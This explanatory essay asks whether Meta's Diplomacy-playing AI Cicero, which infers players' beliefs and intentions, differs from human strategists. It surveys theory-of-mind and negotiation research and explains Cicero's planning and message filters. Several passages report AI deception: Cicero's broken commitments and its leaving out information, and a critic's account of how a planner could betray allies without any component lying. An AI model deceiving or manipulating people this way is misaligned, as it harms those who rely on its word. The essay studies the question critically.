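# Is an AI that infers others' beliefs and intentions to get its way different from a human strategist?

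## What is the disagreement about?

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an AI system from Meta that plays the board game by "inferring players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations" and "generating dialogue in pursuit ...". Almost the same description would fit a good estate agent or a union official negotiating pay. People guess all the time at what others believe and want, and they use the guess to get their way. Most of this is harmless and some of it is kind. AI systems now do something similar in games, bargaining and political persuasion, and observers disagree about whether that is a new danger or ordinary social skill in a machine. The debate took its current form in discussions of Cicero.

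Cicero plays Diplomacy, a game in which seven players command the armies and fleets of the European powers from 1901 onwards. A player who holds 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins outright. Before they move, the players talk privately in pairs about anything they like, such as alliances, truces, whom to attack next and whom to trust, but their promises are not binding. All seven then submit their orders at the same moment, and no dice are involved. An attack on an occupied region needs more support than the defender has, so players make almost no progress unless other players' armies support them. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. The researchers had not told those opponents that one of the players was an AI.

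### The 2022 exchange

Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about risks from AI, discussed Cicero on the day Meta announced it. In the thread *Meta AI announces Cicero*, one reader who had watched a video of a game could not see why anyone was alarmed, since the chat logs looked tame and the bot had not even tried "psychological manipulation or gaslighting". Another, who had played Diplomacy, replied that roughly all the strategy in the game consists of convincing others to work with you, and that Cicero had simply been good at this "in the normal human way".

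The best argument for calm was that Cicero's methods may not have been new. Another commenter doubted that they were, and thought it a mistake to fear Cicero more than the steady progress of general language models (AI systems that learn from text to continue it). Erich Grunewald, who also wrote about Cicero in 2022, held with low confidence that it applied old methods to a new game and was not technologically surprising. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for results, so it tends to produce whatever skills a game rewards, and Diplomacy rewards tactics, persuasion and the occasional betrayal. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's post *On the Diplomacy AI* went further. He compared Cicero's broken promises to those of a computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization, which signs a peace treaty and then attacks at random. He thought behaviour so remote from real life should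 hardly be called deception.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, called the project "among the worser things you could be researching" and saw few realistic benefits to weigh against the risk. Another participant called it "gain-of-function research", a term from virology for making a pathogen more capable in order to study it. That commenter did not think Cicero was an alarming advance, but objected that nobody should deliberately train a model to be good at a game of manipulation and backstabbing. So someone could accept every factual claim made by those who were not alarmed and still want the research to stop.

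Gwern also suspected that Cicero might be dishonest as a whole even if each part was honest. The researchers had built it so that its messages would match the moves it planned at the time of writing. But two plans might come with equally truthful messages, and one of them might tend to leave an ally's border open a few turns later. A planner that chooses by expected payoff may come to favour that plan and then exploit the opening when it appears, cheating the ally without any part of the system having composed a lie.

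Gwern was not sure that Cicero's training worked this way, and the paper gives some reason for doubt. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero weighed its dialogue only by the moves of the current turn and had no model of how talk might affect a relationship over a whole game. That makes a long con less likely but does not rule one out, because Cicero's estimate of how good a position is does look ahead. Meta AI (2022) made a stronger claim in its publicity, saying that Cicero could work out whose support it would need later in the game and then "craft a strategy to win that person's favor". Meta presented this as an achievement, but it is close to what the critics feared. The researchers conceded in an appendix to the paper that a conversational agent might learn to nudge its partner towards an objective, and that this technique could be used to teach someone a skill or to defraud them.

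### Sally's marble

Psychologists call the human ability at issue theory of mind. It is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or explain their behaviour. The best-known test of it appears in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which used a method from the psychologists Wimmer and Perner. A child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it.

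A child who points to the basket understands that Sally has a false belief. Two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, check that the child followed the story. Of 27 typically developing children, averaging about four and a half years old, 23 answered correctly on both trials. The study was about autism, and 16 of the 20 autistic children failed. All 16 pointed to the marble's real location, although every child in the experiment answered the control questions correctly.

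The test requires Sally to have a false belief. If the marble had stayed in the basket, a child could have answered correctly by pointing at it, without thinking about Sally. Leslie (2000) notes that a correct prediction must account for Sally's desire as well as her belief, since she would not look for the marble if she did not want it.

Thoughts about minds can nest, and the order of reasoning is the number of minds inside the thought. "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" is first order, and "Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket" is second order. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, another 2022 forum post, points out that Diplomacy players must reason about what others are reasoning about them, because everyone moves at once. For example, if Russia thinks that Turkey expects an attack, Russia may do better to attack someone else.

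Russia is by then doing more than the children, who only had to predict where Sally would look. Strategic social reasoning means choosing what to do or say based on what one expects others to think and do, and it can serve good or bad ends. A child who knows that Sally will look in the basket can tell her the marble is in the box, or say nothing and keep it.

### Persuasion, deception, manipulation

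Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or dishonestly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the word in much this way, so a doctor's honest advice and a swindler's pitch would both count. The study's term for the honest kind is rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and succeeds only if the case holds up when the other person examines it. Deception means causing false beliefs in others to gain something. Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor open force.

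People who study manipulation define it differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish from legitimate influence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail among the everyday tactics that people call manipulative, and people generally know when they are being nagged. Scholars also disagree about what makes manipulation wrong, when it is wrong.

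Akbulut and colleagues define deception as deliberately causing false beliefs, so calling an AI deceptive requires first deciding whether it does anything deliberately. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids that question by adopting a definition from Ward and colleagues, under which a system counts as believing a proposition if it acts differently when the proposition is true than when it is false. A system that promotes a claim is persuading if it also acts as though the claim were true, and deceiving if it does not. An investigator can test this by changing the system's inputs and watching what it does.

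It is unclear whether such substitutes capture what people mean by the words. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) leaves open whether categories once reserved for persons fit an AI's output when no human intended the influence. The most common complaint about Cicero can be described with a more modest term, "broken commitment", which applies when a player announces a move and then does not make it, whether or not the player meant to mislead anyone.

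### Three things to compare

Suppose a woman is selling a used car, and a buyer has offered $7,500. He has let slip that his old car died last week and that his new job is an hour's drive away. She guesses that he would pay up to $9,000 and holds out for $8,900. Now suppose an AI agent is selling the same car. It receives the same messages, predicts the same limit and holds out for the same price.

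The two sellers do not differ meaningfully in conduct, meaning what each does with its view of the other person. Both held firm and neither lied. They may differ a good deal in process, meaning how each arrived at that view. Perhaps she pictured herself stranded without a car, while the AI drew on patterns in thousands of earlier sales. They almost certainly differ in circumstances, meaning how skilled each one is and what restrains it. She has one buyer that afternoon, and neighbours who will hear about it if she cheats him. The AI may be bargaining with a thousand people in the same hour, none of whom will meet one another. One person can therefore call the sellers alike because of their conduct, and another can call them very different because of the thousand buyers, without contradicting each other.

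In a fair amount of the 2022 exchange, the two sides were addressing different questions. The remark about "the normal human way" was about Cicero's conduct, meaning what it wrote to people and how it won them over. Later evidence about its conduct has mostly favoured the calm side. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports a study in which Cicero was both less deceptive and less persuasive than human players. Mowshowitz was writing about Cicero's circumstances. An AI can send long, detailed replies to all six opponents for an entire game, which a human cannot do, and online players take detailed replies as a sign that someone wants an alliance. Cicero would still have that advantage even if it were milder than any human in every conversation.

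Elsewhere in the thread, two people did disagree about the same thing. One said that Cicero's promise to keep its troops out of Galicia committed it to nothing, because it was only the phrase that winning players tend to use in that position. The other replied that training had tied Cicero's messages to the moves it planned, and that the promise failed because the planner could change the plan afterwards. Both were talking about process, and the paper supports the second person's account of how the system worked. It leaves open whether a plan that the next message can overturn counts as a commitment, though one could ask the same about many human promises.

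The comparisons also overlap when the conduct gets worse. If both sellers falsely add that another buyer is coming at four o'clock, the woman has lied. By Akbulut and colleagues' wording, whether the AI has deceived anyone depends on whether it did so deliberately, which is a question about process. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an investigator would check whether the AI otherwise acts as though a second buyer exists, for instance by keeping four o'clock free. The man who needs a car may pay the extra money in either case.

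## How do people reason strategically about one another?

The term "theory of mind" comes from a paper about a chimpanzee. Premack and Woodruff (1978) called the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes a theory because these states can't be seen and can be used to predict behaviour. Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old who had lived in a laboratory since infancy. They showed her short films of an actor trying to get bananas he couldn't reach, for example because they hung from the ceiling or a box stood in the way. A trainer then gave her two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room to avoid giving the answer away. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes came with the film in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from the box before moving it.

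Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah understood what the actor wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it, but they admitted that the experiment could not settle this. Sarah had often reached for things in her own cage, so she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it. Or she might have put herself in the actor's place and chosen what she would have done, which requires some understanding of his purpose but not of what he knows. They suggested changing the actor. If Sarah's answers depended on who was in the film, she was predicting what that person would do and not just imagining herself there.

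Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, concluded that research on the subject had made no substantial progress, unlike the research on children. Call (2001) argued that chimpanzees know more about what others can see than simple cue-learning would explain, but that this knowledge need not amount to understanding minds. The evidence for theory of mind in apes has since improved. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues reported that apes watching a film tended to look towards the place where a mistaken actor would search. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this result.

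Premack and Woodruff accepted that human expectations also rest on association in very familiar situations, and they thought that people need a theory of mind mainly when something new happens. A car dealer who has heard "my old car died last week" from two hundred buyers may hold out for a higher price without thinking about the buyer's situation. A private seller hearing it for the first time has to work out what it means for the buyer. Both are human strategists, and they may arrive at the same price.

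### Machiavellian intelligence

In the 1960s Alison Jolly noticed that the lemurs she studied in Madagascar were much worse than monkeys at handling objects but about as good at living in groups. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that finding food rarely takes great ingenuity, but living among companions who are also calculating does. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten gave the idea its best-known name in a 1988 collection, *Machiavellian Intelligence*. The hypothesis is that primate intelligence evolved partly because individuals did better if they could outwit their companions and cooperate with them.

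Some of the evidence comes from watching animals. Frans de Waal's *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982) describes male chimpanzees at a Dutch zoo who formed alliances and switched sides in struggles over rank. Other evidence comes from comparing species. Robin Dunbar found in 1992 that primates living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, and Byrne and Nadia Corp found in 2004 that field observers had recorded more deception in species with a larger neocortex. But these are correlations, and diet is a good rival explanation. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, perhaps because they have to remember where fruit is and when it ripens.

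People who accept that theory of mind evolved because of social life still disagree about which part of social life mattered. *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) describes the main alternatives. The Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, named after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, explains theory of mind by the advantages of cooperation. Another hypothesis, which covers only second-order and deeper reasoning, is that such reasoning may have evolved for mixed-motive situations such as negotiation, where people work together to increase the total gain and then compete for shares of it.

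The competitive and cooperative accounts share a weakness. In computer simulations, associative learning can produce both seemingly deceptive behaviour and many forms of cooperation without any reasoning about minds. So even if deception is advantageous, mind-reading may not have evolved to make it possible. The mixed-motive account is too general to test on fossils, but it describes the situations that matter most here. Diplomacy players and car sellers both need the other person's agreement and want more than half of the gains from it.

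### Guessing what others will guess

Premack and Woodruff remarked that people become uncomfortable at about four nested steps of reasoning, such as "Mary knows that John thinks." In games, people usually use fewer steps. Economists have measured this with a contest in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize.

Players who give the others no thought, whom economists call level 0, might pick any number, and their picks average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks two thirds of it, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33.3, and so picks two thirds of that, or 22.2. In general, a level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Everyone picking zero is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which nobody could gain by changing only their own.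 Two thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so no sensible player picks more than that. If everyone knows this, nobody should pick more than 44.4, and repeating the reasoning rules out every number above zero.

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports classroom runs of the contest with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of 20 German marks, then about $13. In the four sessions where the target was two thirds of the average guess, the average first guess was 36.73 and nobody picked zero. Almost half the guesses fell near the level-1 or level-2 number. Across all the versions Nagel ran, only 6–10% of players reasoned to level 3 or beyond. Two thirds of 36.73 is about 24.5, so a typical level-2 player would have come close to winning, while a player who correctly reasoned all the way to zero would have lost to many people who had thought less.

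Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each. The guesses fell towards zero, but the players did not appear to be thinking more deeply. The most common choice was still about two steps down from the previous round's average. Nagel thought the players were simply adjusting to experience, guessing lower if their last guess had been too high.

In the older model, a level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1. In the model that Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) proposed in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, each player expects a mixture of people who think less than she does. She correctly estimates their relative proportions but overlooks the possibility that anyone thinks as hard as she does or harder. The economists defended this partly by citing evidence that people overrate their own skill.

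"A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games" assumes that the share of players who take k steps of reasoning follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 19% take more. A player who takes two steps believes that everyone else takes none or one, in a ratio of two to three. She therefore expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7. A player who takes three steps guesses about 23.9. Further steps barely change the guess, and even a player who took unlimited steps would guess about 22, because she would account for the players who took only a few.

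Across 24 sets of results from this contest, the median estimate of τ, the average number of reasoning steps, was 1.61. Values between one and two fitted the results of nearly 100 games. Steps are counted differently from orders of theory of mind. A one-step player assumes the others choose at random and attributes no thoughts to them, while a two-step player credits them with a belief, which is first-order reasoning. De Weerd and colleagues therefore interpret an average of 1.5 steps as evidence that people mostly don't go beyond first-order theory of mind in such games.

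A low level could mean that players cannot think further, or that they can but doubt that others will. The two-player version of the contest helps separate these explanations. With only two numbers, two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower one, so a player who picks zero cannot lose, and doubts about the opponent are no reason to pick a higher number. People pick zero more often with two players than with three, but much less often than Camerer and colleagues predicted, so at least some of them have failed to see that zero cannot lose.

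Shallow reasoning can still be good enough. In another game, players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter comes very close to the market's capacity, even on the first try. People can also reason more deeply when prompted. De Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge (2015), in *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind*, point out that adults readily follow a story about what one character thinks another believes, but rarely seem to reason that way unprompted in a one-off strategic game.

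### At the bargaining table

Players in a guessing contest know almost nothing about one another, but negotiators can listen to the other side and may come to like them. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) reports three studies with M.B.A. students on whether it helps more to understand what an opponent thinks (perspective taking) or to share what the opponent feels (empathy).

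In the first study, 35 pairs negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller wanted money for a sailing trip and a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. A lower price plus a promise of work would suit both, and 24 pairs found this solution. Pairs who scored higher on a perspective-taking questionnaire were more likely to succeed, though in a closer analysis only the buyer's score mattered. Pairs who scored higher on empathy did slightly worse, but that could have been chance.

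Questionnaire scores cannot show what caused the difference, so the researchers repeated the exercise in a second study and gave the buyers different instructions. They told some to concentrate on their own role, others to imagine what the seller was feeling, and a third group to imagine the seller's thoughts and interests. In a third study, they gave similar instructions to recruiters negotiating a job offer with candidates on eight issues. The two sides wanted the same thing on some issues and opposite things on others, and they could trade concessions on several. The bonus, for instance, was worth up to 4,000 points to the candidate and 1,600 to the recruiter; for holidays, these values were reversed. A pair could therefore earn more points together by giving each side its priority than by meeting halfway on every issue.

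| What the buyer or recruiter was to do | Petrol station deals reached | Seller's satisfaction (1–7) | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on own role | 39% | 5.0 | 5,515 | 5,446 |
| Imagine the other side's feelings | 54% | 6.3 | 5,092 | 6,619 |
| Imagine the other side's thoughts | 76% | 5.7 | 6,220 | 5,930 |

Recruiters who took the candidate's perspective clearly did better than those given ordinary instructions. Their candidates also earned more than candidates whose recruiter thought only of his or her own role. Using this insight for gain therefore benefited both sides.

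The evidence against empathy is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Empathetic recruiters earned less than those given ordinary instructions, but that difference could have been due to chance, as could the gap between 54% and 76% in the petrol station deals. Sellers were most satisfied with how they were treated when the buyer empathized. Galinsky and colleagues acknowledged that this goodwill might help in later negotiations, which a single classroom exercise could not detect.

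Follow-up work by Debra Gilin and three colleagues, including Galinsky, supports a more mixed view. *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart*, an article on the careers website The Glass Hammer, summarises their advice that perspective taking works best when success depends on reading an opponent's strategic intent. But in their experiments, empathy did better in a coalition-forming game where players had to judge how strong the ties between people were. Diplomacy requires both skills, since a player must predict where Turkey will move and also sense whether Turkey and Russia have become friends.

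Researchers can set how deeply a program reasons about others, which they cannot do with a person. De Weerd and colleagues wrote bargaining programs for a game called Colored Trails, in which two players trade coloured chips that they need to cross a board. Neither player can see the other's goal. A zero-order program keeps track of which offers partners have accepted. A first-order program also works out what it would do in the partner's position, so it can use the partner's offers to infer the partner's goal. A second-order program also takes into account that the partner may be making the same inferences about it, so it can choose an offer for the information it gives away. For example, it can offer a red chip to let the partner infer that the program's own route does not need red.

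When two zero-order programs bargained, each did best by being slow to adjust to the other, but if neither adjusted at all, the negotiation failed. A first-order program could prevent this by making concessions, but its zero-order partner then ended up with more. A second-order program usually got more than a first-order one, and two second-order programs divided the gains about equally. De Weerd and colleagues attribute this fairness to "calculated selfishness", since the programs had no preference for fair outcomes and made concessions only to get a better deal. Against a zero-order partner, second-order reasoning had no advantage over first-order reasoning.

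The researchers then had 27 students play 24 games against the programs, eight against each kind. The students knew that they were playing a computer but not that its depth of reasoning varied. On average they scored 60 points more than the zero-order program, 50 points less than the first-order one, and about the same as the second-order one. Their own offers also came to look more like second-order reasoning within a few games when the program used it.

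That result is striking because people in other experiments have usually needed many rounds to reach that depth. Bargaining may bring out abilities that number games do not. But the evidence is indirect. Another program estimated the students' depth of reasoning by comparing their offers with those that programs of each order would have made, and a student could reach the same offer as a second-order program through simpler reasoning. The students also bargained imperfectly, since each could have scored higher overall without lowering the partner's score.

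### Lying and getting caught

The board game Diplomacy gives people more reason to lie than a classroom exercise does. In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues studied 12 games in which players exchanged more than 17,000 messages. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients marked whether it seemed truthful. About one message in twenty was a lie. Recipients missed most of the lies and also distrusted many honest messages. A computer model that used the conversation so far and the balance of power on the board could spot lies nearly as well as the recipients.

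Many of the lies were not about the next move. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a later study of the same games, sorted the lies into types and found that deceptive moves made up less than 1.7% of all messages. Lying may be more common when players are making deals. Of 344 expert-annotated negotiation messages, 59 were lies, or about one in six. But the researchers selected those messages to train a lie detector, so the figure is not a fair estimate for the game as a whole.

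Only one in twenty messages was a lie, despite the game's reputation for treachery. This may be because players need allies for most of the game, and a lie works best on someone who has first received several honest messages. The figure also counts only messages that the sender knew to be false, so it leaves out sincere promises that the sender later broke.

People who are more inclined to manipulate others do not seem to be better at reading minds. Psychologists call this inclination Machiavellianism and measure it with a questionnaire that Richard Christie and Florence Geis published in 1970, which asks how far people agree with statements such as "it is wise to flatter important people". Tünde Paál and Tamás Bereczkei found in 2007 that high scorers were less cooperative than others but no better at theory of mind, and Minna Lyons and colleagues found in 2010 that they were, if anything,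 slightly worse. The tests used short stories and photographs of people's eyes, and interpreting these is not much like deceiving someone, so they could miss a talent that appears only in practice. Still, the results suggest that manipulators differ from other people more in what they are willing to do than in how much they understand.

Anyone comparing an AI with a human strategist should therefore picture an ordinary person who thinks a step or two ahead and misses most of the lies she hears, rather than a master manipulator. Every day she guesses what other people want, often to their benefit as well as her own, and she may settle for less because she feels sorry for the person she is negotiating with.

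## How did Cicero infer what other players would do and use it?

Before each message, Cicero estimated how likely every player was to submit each plausible set of orders that turn, then chose its own orders and words to do well given those estimates. Meta built it in 2022, mainly from a language model that wrote the messages and a planner that decided what they should propose.

### A turn as France

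Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England although both would gain by stopping. Cicero has just asked England to stop. If England agrees to leave the English Channel provided that Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic, Cicero estimates an 85% chance that England will leave and withdraws its fleet. If England refuses, saying that Cicero has fought it all game and might betray it again, Cicero estimates about a 90% chance that England will attack, and attacks Edinburgh. If England also demands that Cicero move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps armies on the coast, because moving them would leave it too exposed.

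The same steps produced all three responses. Cicero first predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversations, then adjusted the predictions by working out what each player stood to gain. It chose its own best move against the adjusted predictions, along with a preferred move for England. The language model wrote several messages to fit those two moves, and filters removed the bad ones. Cicero repeated these steps whenever it sent or received a message. When time ran out, it played the last move it had chosen.

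The first prediction came from imitation. The website webDiplomacy gave the researchers records of 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included dialogue, with almost 13 million messages in all. From these they trained a model to predict what orders people would submit, given the board, the recent moves and the conversations that one player could see. Its output is the anchor policy, a prediction, learned from human games, of how likely a player is to choose each move. (A "move" here means the orders for all of a player's units together. Cicero considered up to 35 of these for each player.)

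A model that only imitates human players is easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes a position in which the imitation model gave a 94% chance that England, the power it was playing, would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, and a human player would have questioned the message, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games, people usually write such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model had learned to associate thanks with agreements without learning which causes which.

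### What a promise is worth

Cicero's protection against this trick was a planning algorithm called piKL. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced it as a way to play well while still playing like a person. It assumes that each player wants to do well but also tends to act as people usually do in that situation. In symbols, each player maximises

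expected value − λ × D(π‖τ)

Here π is the player's policy, meaning the probability of each move, and τ is the anchor policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all moves of π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a)). It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the player favours moves that the anchor policy makes unlikely. The number λ sets how much such departures cost. If everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to

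τ(a) × exp(value(a)/λ)

Suppose Italy has promised to support Cicero this turn. Based on that conversation, the anchor policy gives a 0.7 probability that Italy will support Cicero and a 0.3 probability that it will attack instead. But attacking would be worth 0.6 to Italy and supporting only 0.4, on a scale where 1 is victory. Cicero weights each action by multiplying its anchor probability by an exponential function of that action's value, then divides each weight by the total to get the predicted probabilities.

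| Italy's move | Anchor probability | Value to Italy | Weight, λ = 1 | Prediction, λ = 1 | Weight, λ = 0.1 | Prediction, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.04 | 66% | 38.2 | 24% |
| Attack | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 34% | 121.0 | 76% |

With λ at 1, Italy will probably keep its promise. With λ at 0.1, the temptation matters more, and Italy will probably attack. The promise makes an attack less likely in both cases. If Italy had said nothing and the anchor policy had been evenly split, the predicted chance of an attack would have been 55% with the higher λ and 88% with the lower one. Cicero therefore treated a promise as evidence, whose weight depended on how much Italy would gain by breaking it. It never made a separate judgement about whether Italy was lying. The false thanks from Russia failed for the same reason. They changed the anchor policy, but sending the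 army to Belgium was still a bad move for England.

No single value of λ fits every player, so Cicero used six, from 0.001 to 0.3. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, suggest thinking of these as types of player, some bound to habit and others more inclined to choose whichever move gains them most. The gain of 0.2 in the example is unrealistically large, since an equal share of a seven-player game is only about 0.14. If Italy gained just 0.02 by attacking, the type most bound to habit would attack 31% of the time and the least bound would almost always attack. Averaged over all six types, the chance of an attack is about 65%. Cicero also raised λ when a position was especially uncertain, because the researchers' informal impression was that people then care less about small differences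 in value.

The values in the example are fixed, but in a game they depend on what the other players do. Italy gains less by attacking if Cicero stays home to defend. piKL therefore updates each player's policy against the others' policies, averages the result with earlier rounds and repeats. Cicero ran 256 rounds for each opponent. The process approaches an equilibrium in which no player can do better by changing policy, after subtracting a penalty for departing from the anchor policy, so it has no fixed number of reasoning steps like those in the guessing contest.

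Cicero's estimates of value came from self-play, in which copies of a program play one another and learn from the results. Self-play had produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, but it works badly on its own when a program must cooperate with people, because people use only some of the many possible conventions for cooperating. A program that invented a language by talking to itself would be very unlikely to arrive at English. The researchers therefore used a version of piKL during self-play too, which kept the copies' play close to that of humans. These training games included no conversation because simulating it would have taken too much computation.

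The evidence that piKL made the predictions themselves more accurate is weaker. Jacob and colleagues tested it on 226 human games of Diplomacy without dialogue. With λ at 0.1, it predicted players' orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much in play. In chess, a related method correctly predicted 54.3% of fairly strong players' moves, compared with 53.2% for imitation. So weighing incentives improved the program's play far more than its predictions of people. Neither test included conversation, though, which gives players more ways to exploit an imitator.

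### Secrets

Diplomacy players talk in private, so each knows different things. If Cicero is playing Italy and secretly agrees with Austria to move to Venice, France cannot respond to the plan. If Cicero had run piKL for all seven players at once, France's predicted moves could have adjusted to a plan France had never heard about.

Cicero avoided this by running the algorithm separately for each opponent. To predict France, it used the board, the recent moves and only the messages that it and France had exchanged. It assumed that the other five players followed a simpler policy that ignored conversation. Cicero left out of the calculation whatever France had not been told, much as a child must leave out what Sally doesn't know when predicting where she will look for her marble. But the system contained no explicit record of what France believed.

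This calculation also included Cicero's own moves, predicted as they would be by someone who had read only its conversation with France. France's predicted policy responded to that forecast, not to Cicero's real plan. Meta's project website says that the planner predicts "what moves the players think CICERO will make", which fairly describes the forecast's purpose.

Cicero also had no access to the messages the other players sent one another. Germany might have promised to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich. Cicero could not tell which, but it could predict that France would move wherever Germany was supporting it. Predicting each of the six other players' moves separately would miss this connection, so Cicero sampled 1,000 combinations of their moves and gave more weight to combinations whose moves tend to occur together. Because it had learned these patterns from human games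 and self-play, it could account for secret deals without guessing what anyone had said.

### Choosing moves and words

To choose its own move, Cicero added each option's expected value to 0.003 times the logarithm of that option's anchor probability, and took the option with the highest total. The second term slightly favoured moves that fitted what Cicero had been saying. Suppose its messages made one move 90% likely and another 1% likely. Cicero would still choose the unlikely move if it raised its expected share of the score by more than about 1.35 percentage points.

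Most of the λ values that Cicero used for other players were higher than the 0.003 it used for itself. It therefore predicted that most of them would stick more closely than it did to what their conversations implied. The researchers wanted Cicero to be free to depart from human habits when those habits were poor play. People in guessing contests often similarly assume that others think less hard than they do.

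The planner then guided the language model's messages with an intent, which is the set of moves that Cicero expects itself and its conversation partner to make. More exactly, a message has a given intent if those are the moves the two would most probably make, this turn and over the next few, if neither said anything more. An intent here is a list of moves, not a mental state, so this use of the word leaves open whether an AI can have real intentions.

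Cicero's half of the intent for the current turn was the move it planned to play. For the partner's half, it considered only moves that were reasonably likely according to both piKL and a model of what people would discuss at that point in a conversation. A move qualified if it was at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. Cicero then picked the qualifying move that would benefit it most. A human negotiator does much the same when she asks for the best terms the other side might accept.

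To make the language model follow intents, the researchers had to label millions of old messages with the moves they referred to. The orders that players later submitted were unreliable labels, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. So the researchers trained a labelling model, after removing from its training data the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. They estimated this from how likely the player was to receive a message such as "you lied to me last turn" when the next turn began. When labelling a message, they added a fake ending to the conversation in which both players said that they had entered the orders. In a test on 194 messages, the labels included the orders that the message mentioned 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

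Two expert players checked the model's messages in 126 situations and found that 93% matched Cicero's plan when the model was given intents, compared with 83% when it was not. The experts were members of the research team, but they did not know which version had written each message.

In the final step, sixteen classifiers checked messages for nonsense, and in live games they rejected about half of what the language model wrote. Another filter rejected a message if it made Cicero's planned move seem less likely than before. This filter was meant to catch messages that contradicted the plan. On a test set it caught about 65% of them, but the set had only 20 such messages, so the figure is rough.

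Another filter estimated how a message would affect Cicero's prospects. For each of eight candidate messages, Cicero predicted how the recipient would play after reading it, then calculated how well its own planned move would do. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* gives the underlying assumption as "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". This was the closest Cicero came to choosing words for their effect on someone's mind, although the "beliefs" were again predictions about moves.

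The researchers applied this filter only when the best and worst candidate messages differed enough in value, and they set the threshold so that this happened about 15% of the time. Cicero then dropped the three worst messages and chose at random among the rest. The filter therefore helped it avoid blunders, such as telling a neighbour about a coming attack, rather than find the most effective thing to say. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information", but whether it also lied is disputed.

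### Forty games

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Games ended after the 1908 season, and each player's share of the score depended on the square of their number of supply centres. Cicero's average share was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

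"More than double" makes Cicero's margin sound a little larger than it was, because the shares in each game add up to 100% and every point Cicero won lowered its opponents' average. Its score was about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. This is still a strong result, though one regular player averaged 35% over 11 games.

webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but the researchers did not tell Cicero's opponents which games included an AI until the study was over. They then asked for permission to publish the conversations. They gave two reasons for the secrecy. They wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they thought that people would treat a known bot differently. In earlier experiments without dialogue, some players had tried to identify the AI so that they could attack it. One league player mentioned afterwards that he or she had suspected a bot,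 but nobody exposed Cicero during the games. The scores therefore show how Cicero did among people who thought they were dealing with a person.

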